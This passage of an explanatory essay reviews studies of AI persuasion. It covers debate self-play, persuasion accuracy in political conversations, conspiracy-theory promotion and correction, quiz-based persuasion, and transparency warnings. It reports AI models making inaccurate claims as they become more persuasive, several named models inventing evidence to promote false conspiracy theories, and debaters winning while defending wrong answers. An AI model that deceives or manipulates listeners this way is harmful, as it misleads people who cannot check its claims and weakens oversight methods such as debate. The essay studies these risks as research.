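Self-play accuracy can also hide the risk that a stronger debater will beat a weaker one while defending a wrong answer. In the invented run, judges are most accurate in the middle of training, but a debater from that stage, defending a wrong answer, would beat the original debater defending the correct one 53% of the time. A debater from the end of training would win 74% of the time.

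## What happens to accuracy when a persuader faces no opponent?

In the training experiments, an opponent limited how far a model could mislead its judge, at least for a while. Outside the laboratory, an AI persuader usually has no opponent, so the listener has to notice its errors without help.

The largest studies of persuasion without an opponent measure how much the persuader shifts people's opinions and how accurate its factual claims are. They don't measure judge accuracy, as debate experiments do, because participants don't give a verdict that could be right or wrong.

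Accurate claims can support a false conclusion, as the consultant's genuine quotations about Haron Gorka did, and a careless speaker can defend a true conclusion with invented statistics. So a 10-point fall in claim accuracy isn't comparable to a 10-point fall in judge accuracy. But we can compare whether the two measures rise or fall, and ask whether the methods that make a persuader more effective also make it less truthful. In the reading-comprehension experiments, selecting a lone consultant's most persuasive drafts made judges less accurate.

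### More persuasive and less accurate

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. AI fact-checkers found 466,769 checkable claims in the transcripts and scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of claims, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional human fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

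Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The information prompt, an instruction to rely on facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted opinion less than the plain instruction did. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion shift. Chen and colleagues found that the information prompt doesn't help every model.

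This prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. If the true counts were 10 and 25, only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts about a narrow issue soon runs out of ones it can state reliably.

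The researchers also trained a *reward model*, a version of GPT-4o that learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the listener saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N sampling, with human opinion change as the target instead of an AI judge's verdict. A separate method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table compares these methods with two other changes:

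| Change | Opinion shift, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to invent evidence, instead of the usual information prompt (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 | −2.5 |

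Chance could explain the +0.3 and the −0.7. The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained about 0.6 points from it, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method. Opinion would shift by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The persuader would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

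The false claims look more like a side effect of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. Telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

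### Speed, length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI models with human experts supports this explanation. The study's 43 coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. They still matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

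These limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Listeners rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how well they felt understood.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in opinion shift (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded listeners, the second figure should have been higher. The difference between the two figures is uncertain because there are only 13 averages and groups that make more claims also tend to make more accurate ones. But the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

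Listeners seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

The number of claims is not the whole explanation, however. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which brought the total to only four or five. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The limits also changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

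A model can make many claims and still be accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Listeners apparently don't penalize errors, so accuracy depends heavily on which model a campaign chooses and how its developer trained it.

Facts may also change opinions more readily than behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) again found that information changed attitudes, but found no evidence that it led people to act. The study also detected no correlation between a persuader's effect on attitudes and its effect on actions.

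### How little human persuaders differed

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who tried to change opinions in their first two experiments. Within each group, such as the elite debaters or the randomly chosen workers, skill had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

Differences this small are nearly impossible to rate. The study's margins of error imply that results vary by nearly 20 points from one conversation to the next. Suppose two persuaders each talk to one listener, and the one who produces the larger shift wins. A persuader one standard deviation above average would then beat an average one about 51% of the time, a lead of about 7 Elo points. In American high school policy debate, a gap of one standard deviation is about 174 Elo points.

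The elite debaters held about 18 conversations each. Researchers would need roughly 700 per person before skill explained half of the variation in people's average results, so individual ratings based on these conversations would mostly reflect luck. Differences between groups are easier to detect. AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters would give it a win rate of about 57%, equivalent to a lead of nearly 50 Elo points.

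Strict selection may have made the elite debaters more alike, but the random workers also differed little from one another. A debate may also magnify differences in skill, because a good debater can exploit an opponent's mistakes as well as make a good case.

### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

The link between claims and persuasion has two possible explanations. Listeners may respond to the number of claims, so a persuader would gain by adding more, whether or not they are true. Or listeners may respond to evidence, which should favor true positions because more genuine evidence supports them. Experiments on conspiracy theories help distinguish these explanations because most of the theories are false, so a change in belief is usually also a change in accuracy.

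In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

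Telling the AI to be brief did not weaken its effect either, although it cut the number of claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.3 points per claim, the rate from the 2025 political experiments, the shorter version should have done about 2.6 points worse. It did 2.7 points better, and the margin of error excludes a loss of more than 1.5 points. This is evidence against the idea that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. People may need a few facts that answer their own reasons for believing the theory, and further facts may add little.

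But the facts don't have to be true to persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than those against. The truth did have one advantage in a similar experiment with a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, where arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promoting one.

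The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Promoting a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly less than before. So the rule reduced the model's effect by more than 60% when it argued against the truth, but by little when it defended the truth. If every theory were false and the model argued each side half the time, it would move belief toward the truth by an average of about 3 points with the rule, compared with about 0.5 without it.

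Part of this improvement came from the model abandoning its task. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. When it did argue as instructed, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. A persuader can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side. Even before the researchers added the rule, among conversations promoting a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

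In a further experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually did as they were told:

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting a theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Of three models, the one that lied least was the most effective at promoting theories. Three is too few to establish a rule, but this fits the earlier result that instructing Llama to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points.

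These experiments partly support both readings. People respond to what looks like evidence, but they can't check it during a conversation. The truth has a clear advantage only when something other than the listener keeps the persuader's claims accurate, and even then a persuader can mislead by choosing which facts to mention.

### Questions with a known answer

Quiz questions allow a closer comparison with debate, because researchers can count correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them toward an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Other quiz takers talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or worked alone. The table shows how often they answered correctly:

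| Persuader's assigned answer | No persuader | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Wrong | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Average of the two | 70.2% | 70.2% | 68.8% |

Claude was more persuasive on both sides, but this gave no overall benefit. The difference between 68.8% and 70.2% could be due to chance. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. The average of the two is 70.7%, nearly 5 points below the accuracy of people working alone. These results resemble those for lone consultants.

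The quiz takers resisted wrong answers somewhat, accepting only 46% of those Claude argued for, compared with 89% of the correct ones. Claude's success with wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with correct ones showed no clear decline.

In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed five difficult questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so people followed the consistently wrong adviser at least as readily.

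Without an opponent, listeners have mainly their own knowledge to protect them from being misled. Arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This may explain why the quiz takers did better. They were right 70% of the time without help. In a trial of Jones and colleagues' questions, people were right 47% of the time, which is about chance.

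### Warnings and corrections

A warning can make listeners more cautious without identifying which claims are false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points. Labeling it as AI made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

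Suspicion can reduce the effect of true arguments too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to remain truthful while correcting people's false beliefs. It was less effective when people had first read that ChatGPT was biased toward the opposing political party.

Correcting specific claims worked more selectively. After GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory to people, Costello and colleagues had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. In the experiment with newer models, similar corrections reversed the effect of promoting a theory but preserved the effect of arguing against one.

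The conditions were easier than those in a debate. The researchers told people when the first AI had misled them, and the second AI was always supposed to correct errors. In a debate, an honest speaker may face an opponent whose task is to make true claims look false.
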